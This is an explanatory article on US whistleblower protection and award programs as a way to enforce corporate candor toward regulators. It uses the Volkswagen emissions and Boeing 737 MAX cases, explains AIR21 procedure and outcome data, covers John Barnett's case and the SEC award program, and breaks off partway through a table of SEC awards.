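# Whistleblower Protection and Rewards as Enforcement of Candor Toward Regulators

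## Why regulators depend on company candor, and what insiders can add

A whistleblower is a current or former insider of an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws encourage these reports, mainly by protecting whistleblowers from punishment and in some cases by paying them. In the United States, one purpose of these laws is to enforce candor toward regulators, which means telling an agency the truth, including unwelcome facts that it needs but has not asked about.

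Facts that a regulator has not asked for matter a great deal, because it often does not know what to ask. For example, under the Clean Air Act a manufacturer may not sell a new car model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate for it. The manufacturer submits a signed written application that reports the results of emissions tests done under a published federal procedure, describes every device that can turn the emissions controls up or down, and gives a reason for each. The EPA then bases its decision largely on that application.

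Other agencies are in much the same position. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares and bonds, requires sellers to disclose their accounts and risks but does not judge whether an investment is a good one. The seller's own managers and accountants prepare these disclosures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets employees of an aircraft maker check parts of a new design on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, whom the FAA calls authorized representatives. This arrangement makes sense because the people who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones who designed it. But the agency then knows only what the company has chosen to tell it, plus whatever its own staff can find.

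A company may leave out an awkward fact because it can delay an approval or lose the company a sale. Other reasons are less sinister. Sometimes engineers disagree about whether a test result means anything, one team knows a fact while another writes to the regulator, or nobody passes the fact on because no rule requires it. Volkswagen's managers hid their emissions software for money. All of these reasons seem to have been at work at Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX.

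### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted as true the statement of facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department. According to that statement, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realized that it could not both meet the stricter nitrogen oxide limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. So the engineers, on instruction, wrote software that could tell when a car was being tested. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using a fixed and published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, the car met the limits. On the road, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. American law forbids such software, which it calls a defeat device.

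Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and could "absolutely not be used" for the American project. That autumn lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who heard them in November, decided to go ahead anyway, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors, each of whom told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then improved the software by adding a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. One of the two supervisors approved the addition in April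 2013.

All these objections went up the company's own hierarchy, and none of them reached an American regulator. (The statement of facts uses "supervisor" for senior staff below the management board, so these admissions do not settle what the board knew.)

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy when they measured what three diesel cars emitted on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. The EPA had missed it, as the title of the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) indicates. The agency was still using older tests that the software could fool, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. More diligence might not have helped. According to Fox Business' *Audit*, outside experts told the auditors that regulators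 had overlooked no clear red flags, given how sophisticated the scheme was.

The road tests showed that something was wrong but not what. From 2014 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for sale in that state, worked with the EPA to find the cause and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. A task force inside the company prepared the answers, offering repairs and blaming driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators eventually threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script to keep the software hidden at a meeting with CARB the next day.

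At the meeting, in El Monte, California, one Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials that certain cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Nobody from Volkswagen had explained this to American regulators before. Fifteen days later a supervisor admitted to CARB and the EPA that the cars had a defeat device, while giving the false impression of having only just learned of it. The EPA issued a public notice of violation on September 18.

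The employee supplied very little information, but it explained the numbers, which more than a year of testing and questioning had failed to do. It is hard to say how far this hastened Volkswagen's confession, since the company also badly needed approval for its 2016 cars. It also did not bring out everything. Between the two meetings, some employees in Germany who expected an order to preserve documents destroyed them instead. The larger 3.0-liter engines, developed by the Volkswagen subsidiary Audi, had their own defeat device, which Volkswagen publicly denied on November 2. Audi admitted it to the EPA later that month and was still making admissions in July 2016. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over some 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

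### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently.

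Two FAA groups had to approve the aircraft. One judged whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need to move over from the previous 737, and it relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell it what had changed. The training decision mattered financially to Boeing because its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure estimated in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that this could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

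Boeing's settlement with the Justice Department (2021) describes what the company did not tell the evaluation group. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the group that MCAS could act only during a sharp high-speed turn, a maneuver that airline passengers never experience. Boeing then extended the software to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the extension but not the evaluation group, which in August 2016 provisionally agreed that training on a computer or tablet would be enough.

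That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the change while flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," and the colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because no one had told them. The error had been unintentional until then, but neither man corrected the group's understanding. Within days, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's draft report on training, saying that the software worked only outside normal flight. The group agreed, and neither its July 2017 report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS.

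These are admissions by the company, not a verdict on either pilot. When the department announced the settlement, one of its officials said Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor." Michigan Public (2021) reported that Boeing played down any corporate responsibility and blamed the two pilots.

The House staff found that well more than two people knew of the risks. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and judged the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives, the employees who were supposed to look after the FAA's interests, knew of that test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Another representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016,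 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted them and the FAA never heard about them. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsh, but these details come from Boeing's own emails and documents.

Boeing maintained that no rule had required it to share the result of the ten-second test. The House staff accepted that but still called the silence inexcusable. A company can comply with every reporting rule without telling its regulator the most important fact.

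Fear is part of the reason none of these employees went to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower later gave to the committee, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Knowledge was also divided among employees. The chief project engineer, who approved the expansion of MCAS, told the committee's staff that he had not known that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the ten-second test existed. An employee who wanted to warn the FAA might have known only one of these facts and not seen why it was urgent.

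Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer and the insider whom press coverage most often connects with the MAX, did not warn about MCAS before the crashes. Gates, Miletich and Kamb (2019), in *Boeing whistleblower*, reported for *The Seattle Times* that he filed an internal ethics complaint seven weeks after the second crash, in late April 2019. It concerned a different system, synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from independent data and can expose a faulty sensor. Ewbank's group had proposed it around 2014, and by his account managers turned it down three times because of cost and the possible effect on pilot training. He left Boeing in April 2015, before the company made MCAS depend on a single sensor, and returned in November 2018, the month after the first crash.

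Three former colleagues agreed with Ewbank that synthetic airspeed might have prevented the crashes, though he did not claim certainty in his complaint. A former chief pilot on the program disagreed about how ready the system had been and defended Boeing's safety culture. Ewbank also wrote that when European regulators asked about autothrottle incidents, he found five more in Boeing's records and a manager decided not to report them to the regulators.

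### Who counts as a whistleblower

Ewbank wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances." In law, retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for a protected disclosure. A statute protects a disclosure only if its content, its recipient and the person making it all meet the statute's conditions. An accurate warning about a real danger can go unprotected because the employee sent it to the wrong office, or because the danger breaks no rule that the statute covers.

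The term "insider channel" is much wider, covering any route, legally protected or not, by which a person inside a company gets information to a regulator or other overseer. The meeting in El Monte was such a route for the Volkswagen employee. Ewbank filed his complaint inside Boeing, which later sent it to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019). In June 2020 he himself wrote to a Senate committee that the design's problems needed fixing before the MAX flew again, Gates reported in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*.

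A whistleblower differs from a leaker, a subpoenaed witness and a company that reports itself. A leaker gives confidential material to someone, usually a journalist, who can publish it but has no power to act on it. Whoever showed Ewbank's complaint to *The Seattle Times* was a leaker. A witness under subpoena speaks because the law compels it, and investigators must already know whom to summon and roughly what to ask. A whistleblower volunteers, and so can raise a matter that nobody was looking into. When a company reports itself, as Volkswagen did on September 3, 2015, its managers choose when to confess and how much, and Volkswagen's confession covered only the smaller engines.

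American law encourages whistleblowers to come forward in four ways. Protection statutes, such as the aviation law AIR21 of 2000, prohibit punishing an employee for a protected disclosure. Award programs, of which the SEC's is the best known, pay the person whose information led to a case a share of the money the government collects. The False Claims Act lets a private person, called the relator, bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf for a share of any recovery. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including through a contract that pays an employee to stay silent.

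All four act on the individual, while the duty of candor falls on the company. Insiders might support that duty in two ways. They might replace the company's disclosure by telling the regulator what the company will not, which requires an employee who knows enough and dares to speak. Or they might make the company more likely to disclose, because managers who expect someone to talk have reason to talk first. That could work even if hardly anyone ever blew the whistle, provided that managers believed someone would. Volkswagen's confession, two weeks after one employee broke ranks, looks like the second effect, but it is a single case and cannot prove it, especially since the company also faced the prospect of being refused a certificate. The AI incidents of 2026 have since raised the question of whether insiders replace or prompt disclosure at the companies that train the most capable AI models.

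## Protection from retaliation: the aviation law AIR21

A protection statute forbids retaliation and gives the employee a way to reverse the punishment or win compensation for it. It does not oblige any agency to act on the employee's warning.

Under the U.S. law AIR21 (the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century), aviation workers who believe their employer punished them for reporting a safety violation can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. The FAA, not OSHA, makes decisions about the aircraft. OSHA sends the FAA a copy of each complaint, and the FAA may comment on the case but is not a party to it.

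Two rulings in a Department of Labor digest of AIR21 cases (2021) illustrate the division. In *Hoffman v. NetJets Aviation* (2011), an employee asked the department's review board to strike down a company policy that made pilots tell management before they wrote up a safety problem. The board refused because it had no general power over company policies and Hoffman had not proved retaliation. In *Shi v. Moog* (2019), an employee based in China had complained about counterfeit parts in aircraft built in the United States. The FAA had investigated the matter, but he lost because AIR21 does not protect people whose main workplace is abroad. A retaliation claim can therefore succeed or fail whether or not the FAA acts on the warning.

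### Whom and what the law covers

AIR21 originally covered air carriers (airlines) and their contractors and subcontractors. Employees of an aircraft manufacturer had to argue that their employer was a contractor to the airlines. This sometimes worked, but resolving the question could take years. For example, an employee of Bombardier, a Canadian aircraft maker, said the company had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft it had tested in Kansas. OSHA dismissed his complaint because Bombardier was not an air carrier. A Labor Department judge let the case continue, and Bombardier sued the department to stop it. A federal court dismissed that suit in November 2015, and the parties settled the next year, before anyone had decided whether Bombardier had retaliated.

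Congress closed this gap in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, through section 118 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026), revised that April, the law now covers any company that holds an FAA certificate to design, produce or fly aircraft or to run an airline, along with its contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Contractors are covered only if their work affects safety. The law also protects former employees and job applicants. The Labor Department's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003), still refer only to air carriers and their contractors, so an engineer at an aircraft maker who read only those rules might conclude that AIR21 offered no protection.

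AIR21 protects employees who give, or are about to give, their employer or the federal government information about an actual or alleged violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. A complaint to a supervisor counts as much as a call to the FAA's safety hotline, but the law does not list journalists as recipients.

The employee must have actually believed that someone had broken the rules, or was about to, and the belief must be one that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have held. It can turn out to be wrong. The report needs only enough detail for someone to investigate it, and does not have to name the rule.

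Refusing to do unsafe work can also be protected. In *Hirst v. Southeast Airlines* (2004), a pilot noticed that the maximum weight of the aircraft he was about to fly had gone up from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds, and asked for written proof that the change was proper. A captain told him to fly anyway, and when he refused, told him to turn in his manuals and identification. A Labor Department judge found that the airline had unlawfully fired him. The judge explained that airlines make money by flying on time, while a pilot who records a defect can ground an aircraft until someone fixes it.

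AIR21 protects reports of violations, but not reports of danger alone. If Boeing was right that no rule required it to tell the FAA about the ten-second simulator test, an engineer who reported the company's silence would have been protected only if they reasonably believed that some rule did, or that the design itself broke one. This limit probably does less harm in aviation than it would elsewhere, because the FAA regulates the design, production and operation of aircraft in such detail that most serious dangers involve a rule. In an industry with few safety rules, the same wording would protect very few reports.

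An employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule without any direction from the employer loses protection, but the employer has to prove it.

### From complaint to court

Employees have 90 days to file a complaint from when they learn of the punishment, and OSHA extends the deadline only in limited circumstances. They can complain orally or in writing, in any language. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, punishment includes dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, mockery, false accusations of poor work, and making conditions so bad that the employee quits.

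OSHA first checks whether the complaint describes a protected disclosure, an employer who knew or suspected the employee had made it, a punishment, and some reason to think the disclosure and the punishment were connected. Close timing is normally enough to suggest a connection. The employer has 20 days to respond, and OSHA is supposed to issue written findings within 60 days of the filing. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it can order the employer to take the employee back and pay lost wages, damages and legal costs.

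Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department. If neither side objects, the findings become final and no court can review them. At a hearing, the judge considers the case afresh, and both sides can demand documents from each other beforehand and present witnesses. This gives employees a second chance if OSHA handled their complaint badly, but OSHA usually takes no part, so they must build the case themselves, usually with a lawyer.

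The losing side can then ask the department's Administrative Review Board to take the case, and the Secretary of Labor can review the board's decision. Either side can go to a federal court of appeals only after that.

Unlike some other whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, AIR21 has no "kick-out" provision letting employees take their claims to federal district court if the Labor Department has not decided them within a certain time. In *Neely v. Boeing* (2018), a federal court in Washington State held that employees cannot bring their own AIR21 suits in district court.

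### The burden of proof

The most important part of AIR21 for employees may be its burden of proof. The employee must show that the protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it affected the decision in any way, alone or with other factors. The employer then loses unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. That standard is higher than the ordinary civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

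Suppose an aircraft maker lays off an inspector a month after the inspector reported missing records. The inspector's manager knew about the report and had complained about it. The company says it was cutting the team anyway and the inspector had the weakest performance record. Both the report and the cuts may have contributed to the layoff. Under AIR21, the inspector needs to show only that the report played some part, not that it was the decisive reason, which could be too hard to prove when motives are mixed. The company must then produce strong evidence that it would have laid the inspector off anyway, such as a ranking of the whole team that it drew up before the report and applied to everyone.

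The argument for this rule is that the employer controls the personnel records and knows why it acted, while the employee often has little evidence besides timing and a few remarks. The objection is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work can file a safety report first and make the dismissal legally risky. The law partly addresses this by requiring the employee to genuinely and reasonably believe in the violation, and the employer can document its reasons. OSHA must also drop a case without investigating if the employer meets its burden at the outset. OSHA's figures show that AIR21 claims are still not easy to win.

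### Reinstatement before the hearing

AIR21 cases can take years, and an employee without a job may have to settle or leave the industry before a judge hears the case. The law therefore provides for preliminary reinstatement. If OSHA finds reasonable cause and orders the employer to take the employee back, reinstatement takes effect as soon as the employer receives the order, even if the employer objects. An objection suspends the rest of the order. Reinstatement is not available if the employer shows that the employee is a security risk.

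Critics say that this protection may do little against an employer who refuses to comply. OSHA cannot force a company to take an employee back. Someone has to ask a federal court to do it, and it is not clear that courts have the power. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that borrows AIR21's procedure, a federal appeals court threw out an injunction that enforced a preliminary reinstatement order. One judge concluded that the statute lets courts enforce only final orders. Another thought the order was invalid because OSHA had not given the employer a fair chance to answer the evidence. The third dissented and would have enforced the order.

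No majority held that courts lack the power, so the case did not settle the question. The Labor Department's rules address the fairness problem, at least on paper, by requiring OSHA to tell the employer the substance of the evidence and allow ten business days for a response before ordering reinstatement. The department can also point out that Congress made reinstatement effective despite objections, which would mean little if employers could ignore it. But even after the 2020 reform, an employer can still argue that the enforcement clause covers only final orders. Congress could remove that argument by naming preliminary orders in the clause.

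Employees are in a stronger position once an order is final. In one case the Department of Labor lists, the charter company Metropolitan Jets objected too late to OSHA's findings in favor of an employee named Kestler. A judge dismissed the objection in August 2020 and reinstated the findings, and an enforcement action followed in federal court in Virginia.

### How complaints end

Few AIR21 cases reach a reinstatement order. OSHA publishes how many cases it opens and how it resolves them. As of May 2026, the latest year on its data page was fiscal 2023, which ended on September 30, 2023.

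| Fiscal year | New cases | Decisions | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | 101 | 4 | 16 | 73 | 8 |
| 2019 | 80 | 84 | 1 | 15 | 50 | 18 |
| 2020 | 67 | 83 | 1 | 19 | 54 | 9 |
| 2021 | 57 | 78 | 2 | 12 | 56 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61 | 72 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 5 |
| 2023 | 64 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 |
| Total | 417 | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 |

Over the six years, OSHA found merit in fewer than 3 percent of the cases it decided and dismissed 68 percent. Another 17 percent ended in settlements, which OSHA counts as a positive outcome for the employee, although the figures do not show what the employee received. The figures also do not show why OSHA dismissed complaints, so the dismissals could reflect weak claims or weak investigations. An employee whose complaint OSHA dismisses can still win before a judge.

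The number of new cases has fallen since its peak of 116 in fiscal 2015, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*. It did not jump when the law began to cover manufacturers in December 2020. The pandemic may have hidden an increase, or manufacturers' employees may already have been filing as employees of contractors, as several at Boeing did.

Al Jazeera's *Boeing hit with 32 whistleblower claims, as dead worker's case reviewed* (April 2024) reported on documents that the outlet had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They listed 32 retaliation complaints against Boeing that OSHA had received between December 2020 and March 2024. Thirteen were under the aviation safety law, 15 were under the workplace safety law, two concerned fraud and one concerned toxic chemicals. The report did not classify the remaining one. In two cases the employee received money. OSHA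 took no action in the other cases with a reported outcome, most often because the employee had filed too late (seven cases). Filing deadlines range from 30 to 180 days depending on the law. Five cases were still open. The documents did not describe the allegations, so they do not show how many of the complaints were justified.

These complaints cover only retaliation, while reports about the aircraft themselves go elsewhere, including to the FAA. After a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, the FAA received more than 11 times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing in five months as in all of 2023, according to TIME. Legal protection was the same before and after the accident, so the increase suggests that many employees had concerns but had not thought them worth reporting, or had not dared to report them, until the accident drew the attention of the FAA and the public.

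OSHA has long missed the 60-day deadline. Around 2018 it took an average of 272 days to decide a whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and the number of investigators had dropped from 100 in 2014 to 76. The average age of its open cases fell from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in fiscal 2025, after OSHA set up special teams to work on the oldest ones. These averages cover all 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, not just AIR21. The whistleblower program shrank from the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 to 114 in fiscal 2026, while new cases rose to 3,352 in fiscal 2025.

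In its budget request for fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed to keep only whistleblower cases under the workplace safety law and to send those under the other 24 laws, including AIR21, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. It argued that the other laws had slowed its work considerably and warned that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. The plan would move 38 of the 114 positions, roughly in line with the 30 percent of complaints that come under the other laws, but the new office would also take on several unrelated civil rights programs. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm for employers, concluded that the practical effect was unknown.

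Cases face further delay after OSHA finishes. The Department of Labor reported that the judges' docket of whistleblower and similar cases stood at 14 months in fiscal 2025, and projected 22 months for fiscal 2027. The review board took almost nine months on average. At the 2025 pace, a case that went through every stage would take more than two years to reach a court of appeals, and some take much longer. *Petitt v. Delta Air Lines*, for example, went to the judges in fiscal 2018. A judge ruled for the employee in December 2020, the review board sent the case back in March 2022, and the parties settled that October.

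### John Barnett's case

John Barnett worked at Boeing for 32 years, 17 of them as a quality manager. In November 2010 he moved to the company's plant in North Charleston, South Carolina, which builds the 787 Dreamliner. Most public information about his dispute with Boeing comes from his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which gives his side. No judge tested its allegations at a trial.

Quality managers help keep the build record, which traces every part of an aircraft and every defect that inspectors found. The FAA relies on this record because its own staff cannot watch every part being installed. Barnett alleged that managers pressed him to leave things out of it. He said workers took parts from one aircraft and put them in another without any paperwork, and managers told him to stop documenting it. In 2014 he found that floor fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches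 long onto wiring and electrical equipment. A manager told him that removing the ceiling panels to clean out the slivers would cost too much, and took him off the project. He also objected when another group closed the files on lost defective parts without looking for the parts. He said FAA rules required Boeing to report such losses.

In 2016, 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles failed to discharge in a test. Barnett concluded that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would also fail. The test alone does not support that conclusion, because the bottles came from an area where the plant set material aside and may not have been typical. The failures were still a good reason to investigate, but Barnett alleged that managers removed him from the investigation.

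Barnett used Boeing's internal channels repeatedly, with mixed results. In 2013, after his team had complained to the ethics office, the company demoted a senior manager. The ethics office upheld Barnett's own complaint about the next manager in 2014, but he said nothing came of it. A month later his performance rating dropped to 15, below the 18 needed for a satisfactory rating. His reviewer criticized him for putting process violations in emails instead of raising them face to face. He applied for jobs elsewhere in Boeing and said managers blocked him. In January 2017 he learned that he was one of 49 people listed in an email titled "Quality Managers to get rid of."

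He filed his AIR21 complaint three days later, on January 16, 2017, went on medical leave the following week, and retired on March 1. Only events after mid-October 2016 fell within the 90-day filing limit, and the poor ratings dated from years earlier. His lawyers therefore argued that the incidents formed a single hostile work environment, which courts treat as one continuing wrong, and that it had forced him out.

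OSHA took up to four years to investigate, according to Barnett's lawyer, Robert Turkewitz (WBUR, 2024), and then dismissed the complaint. Its reasons are known only secondhand. In a March 2024 email obtained by Al Jazeera, OSHA's chief of staff wrote that a department spokesman had said there was no evidence of a violation of "the underlying laws." If that phrase meant aviation safety rules, the explanation would be hard to reconcile with AIR21, which protects employees who reasonably but wrongly believe that someone broke those rules. The spokesman may have meant only that OSHA had found no retaliation. In the same email, the chief of staff asked whether OSHA had passed any of Barnett's safety concerns to the FAA, so the agency's leadership did not know seven years after he filed the complaint.

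Barnett asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, which was scheduled for June 2024. In March he traveled to Charleston to testify under oath, and Boeing's lawyers questioned him for a full day. He took his own life on March 9, before his testimony was complete.

His mother continued the retaliation case, and the family also sued Boeing over his death (Catchpole, *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower*). The wrongful death lawsuit blamed the company for his post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and panic attacks (Schweller, 2025, *Boeing Settles Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Family of Deceased Whistleblower*). In September 2025, Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 for the wrongful death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs (Insurance Journal, 2025). A separate confidential settlement ended the retaliation case after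 more than eight and a half years, and no judge ever ruled on whether Boeing had punished him for his reports. Boeing denied contributing to his death and said it had reviewed and addressed his concerns years earlier.

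## Payment for tips: the SEC whistleblower award program

The SEC's whistleblower program pays for information, whereas AIR21 could at best have given John Barnett his job back and compensated him for what he had lost. Congress created the SEC program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, by adding Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act.

Under Section 21F, the SEC must pay an award to a person who volunteered information that led to a successful case. Awards are separate from protection against retaliation. A whistleblower who keeps their job can still collect millions. An employee who is fired over a tip that does not lead to a successful case may be able to sue the employer but gets no award.

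The program also differs from a qui tam suit, which the relator can often continue even if the government declines to join. Only the SEC can bring the case that leads to an award. If its staff read a tip and do nothing, the whistleblower cannot sue on the government's behalf and receives no award.

### From tip to award

To earn an award, a tip must be voluntary and original. Under the SEC rule in eCFR's *Other definitions*, a tip is voluntary if the person sends it before the SEC, another federal authority, Congress or a state attorney general asks them about the subject. An engineer who waits until investigators call does not qualify, even if no subpoena compels an answer. A tip is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. It cannot come only from news reports, court hearings or government documents, but analysis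 of public records can qualify if it reveals something not generally known. Outsiders such as investors and traders can therefore win awards too.

Some insiders normally cannot win awards for what they learn at work. SEC rules exclude employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, executives and directors who heard about the misconduct from someone else, and outside firms that a company hires to investigate misconduct. Companies rely on these people to find and fix wrongdoing, and a large award could tempt them to go straight to the SEC instead. The exclusion ends 120 days after they report the problem to their supervisor or to the company's audit committee, chief legal officer or chief compliance officer. It also does not apply if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, or they must tell the SEC to prevent substantial financial harm to the company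 or its investors.

The tip must then lead to an SEC case that ends in an order for more than $1 million in sanctions. It can do this by causing the staff to open an investigation, reopen an old one or look into something new, or by contributing significantly to an investigation already under way. Under the U.S. Code, the whistleblowers in a case together receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, which may be less than the amount ordered.

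If a court orders a company to pay $5 million and the SEC collects $4 million, the award is between $400,000 and $1.2 million. If the court orders $900,000 and the company pays all of it, there is no award, however good the tip was. A whistleblower can also receive nothing from a large order if the company has no money. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses, but paid nothing because it had not collected anything, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If the SEC's case passes the threshold, the whistleblower can also claim a share of what other authorities, such as the Justice Department, collect in cases based on the same tip.

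To choose a percentage, the SEC considers how much the information mattered, how much the person helped afterwards and how far the case served its enforcement goals. It pays less to people who waited too long or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. Since December 2020 it has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and they did nothing that would count against them. In the example, the whistleblower would probably receive $1.2 million.

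A whistleblower can file anonymously through a lawyer, who keeps a signed copy of the form (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The SEC must learn the whistleblower's name before it pays an award. It must keep confidential any information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity, unless it has to give that information to a defendant in a public case.

The SEC posts a notice of each case with sanctions above $1 million, and whistleblowers must apply for an award within 90 days, according to the SEC. The staff make a preliminary determination, which applicants can ask them to reconsider, and the Commission issues the final order. Applicants then have 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court can decide whether the SEC was right to refuse an award, but it cannot change the size of an award between 10 and 30 percent.

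### Reporting to the company first

Employees do not have to tell their company before they go to the SEC, but the SEC has tried to make sure that they lose nothing by telling the company first. If an employee reports internally and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime does not get ahead of them. Using the company's reporting system can also raise the award percentage.

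An employee who reports internally can also claim an award based on everything the company gives the SEC after investigating the report, provided that the employee sends the SEC the same information within 120 days of the internal report. This part of the program fits best with candor toward regulators because it pays insiders for prompting a company to disclose, as well as for disclosing in its place. A company that learns of the internal report also has a reason to confess quickly, because it knows the employee has about four months to go to the SEC and still have the tip treated as made on the date of the internal report.

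### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before reporting internally. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterwards. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had not reported to the SEC before he was fired.

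The Court relied on Section 21F's definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission," since the section's ban on retaliation protects whistleblowers. Somers argued that the ban also covers disclosures protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which include reports to a supervisor. The SEC had read the law the same way. The government argued that the Court's reading would leave the part covering Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures with very little effect. The Court answered that this part still protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager and is then fired over the report to the manager.

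Under this definition, two employees could be fired for giving the same warning to the same manager, and only the one who had also written to the SEC could sue under Dodd-Frank, even if the company knew nothing about the letter. That result is odd, but the definition is clear, and Congress could change it.

The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) brought the agency's own rule into line with the decision. According to FindLaw's *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections*, employees must now qualify as whistleblowers, by giving the SEC the information in writing, before the retaliation happens. Someone who warns a manager, loses their job and only then writes to the SEC has written too late to be protected. Employees do not have to meet the conditions for an award to receive this protection.

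Employees who report to the SEC only after their employer retaliates lose Dodd-Frank's remedies for retaliation. Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers go straight to federal court, gives them years to sue where AIR21 gives them 90 days to complain, and entitles them to twice their lost pay. Employees of public companies can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they complain to OSHA within 180 days, which Somers had not done. Employees of private companies generally do not have that option.

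An employee who understands the ruling has good reason to write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, or at least on the same day. This hurts companies that would have fixed the problem if they had heard about it first, and it partly defeats the SEC's efforts to encourage internal reports.

### What the SEC has paid

By the end of fiscal 2023, the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people. The largest award was $279 million, in May 2023. Awards then fell sharply and partly recovered. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and those for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

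| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | about $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
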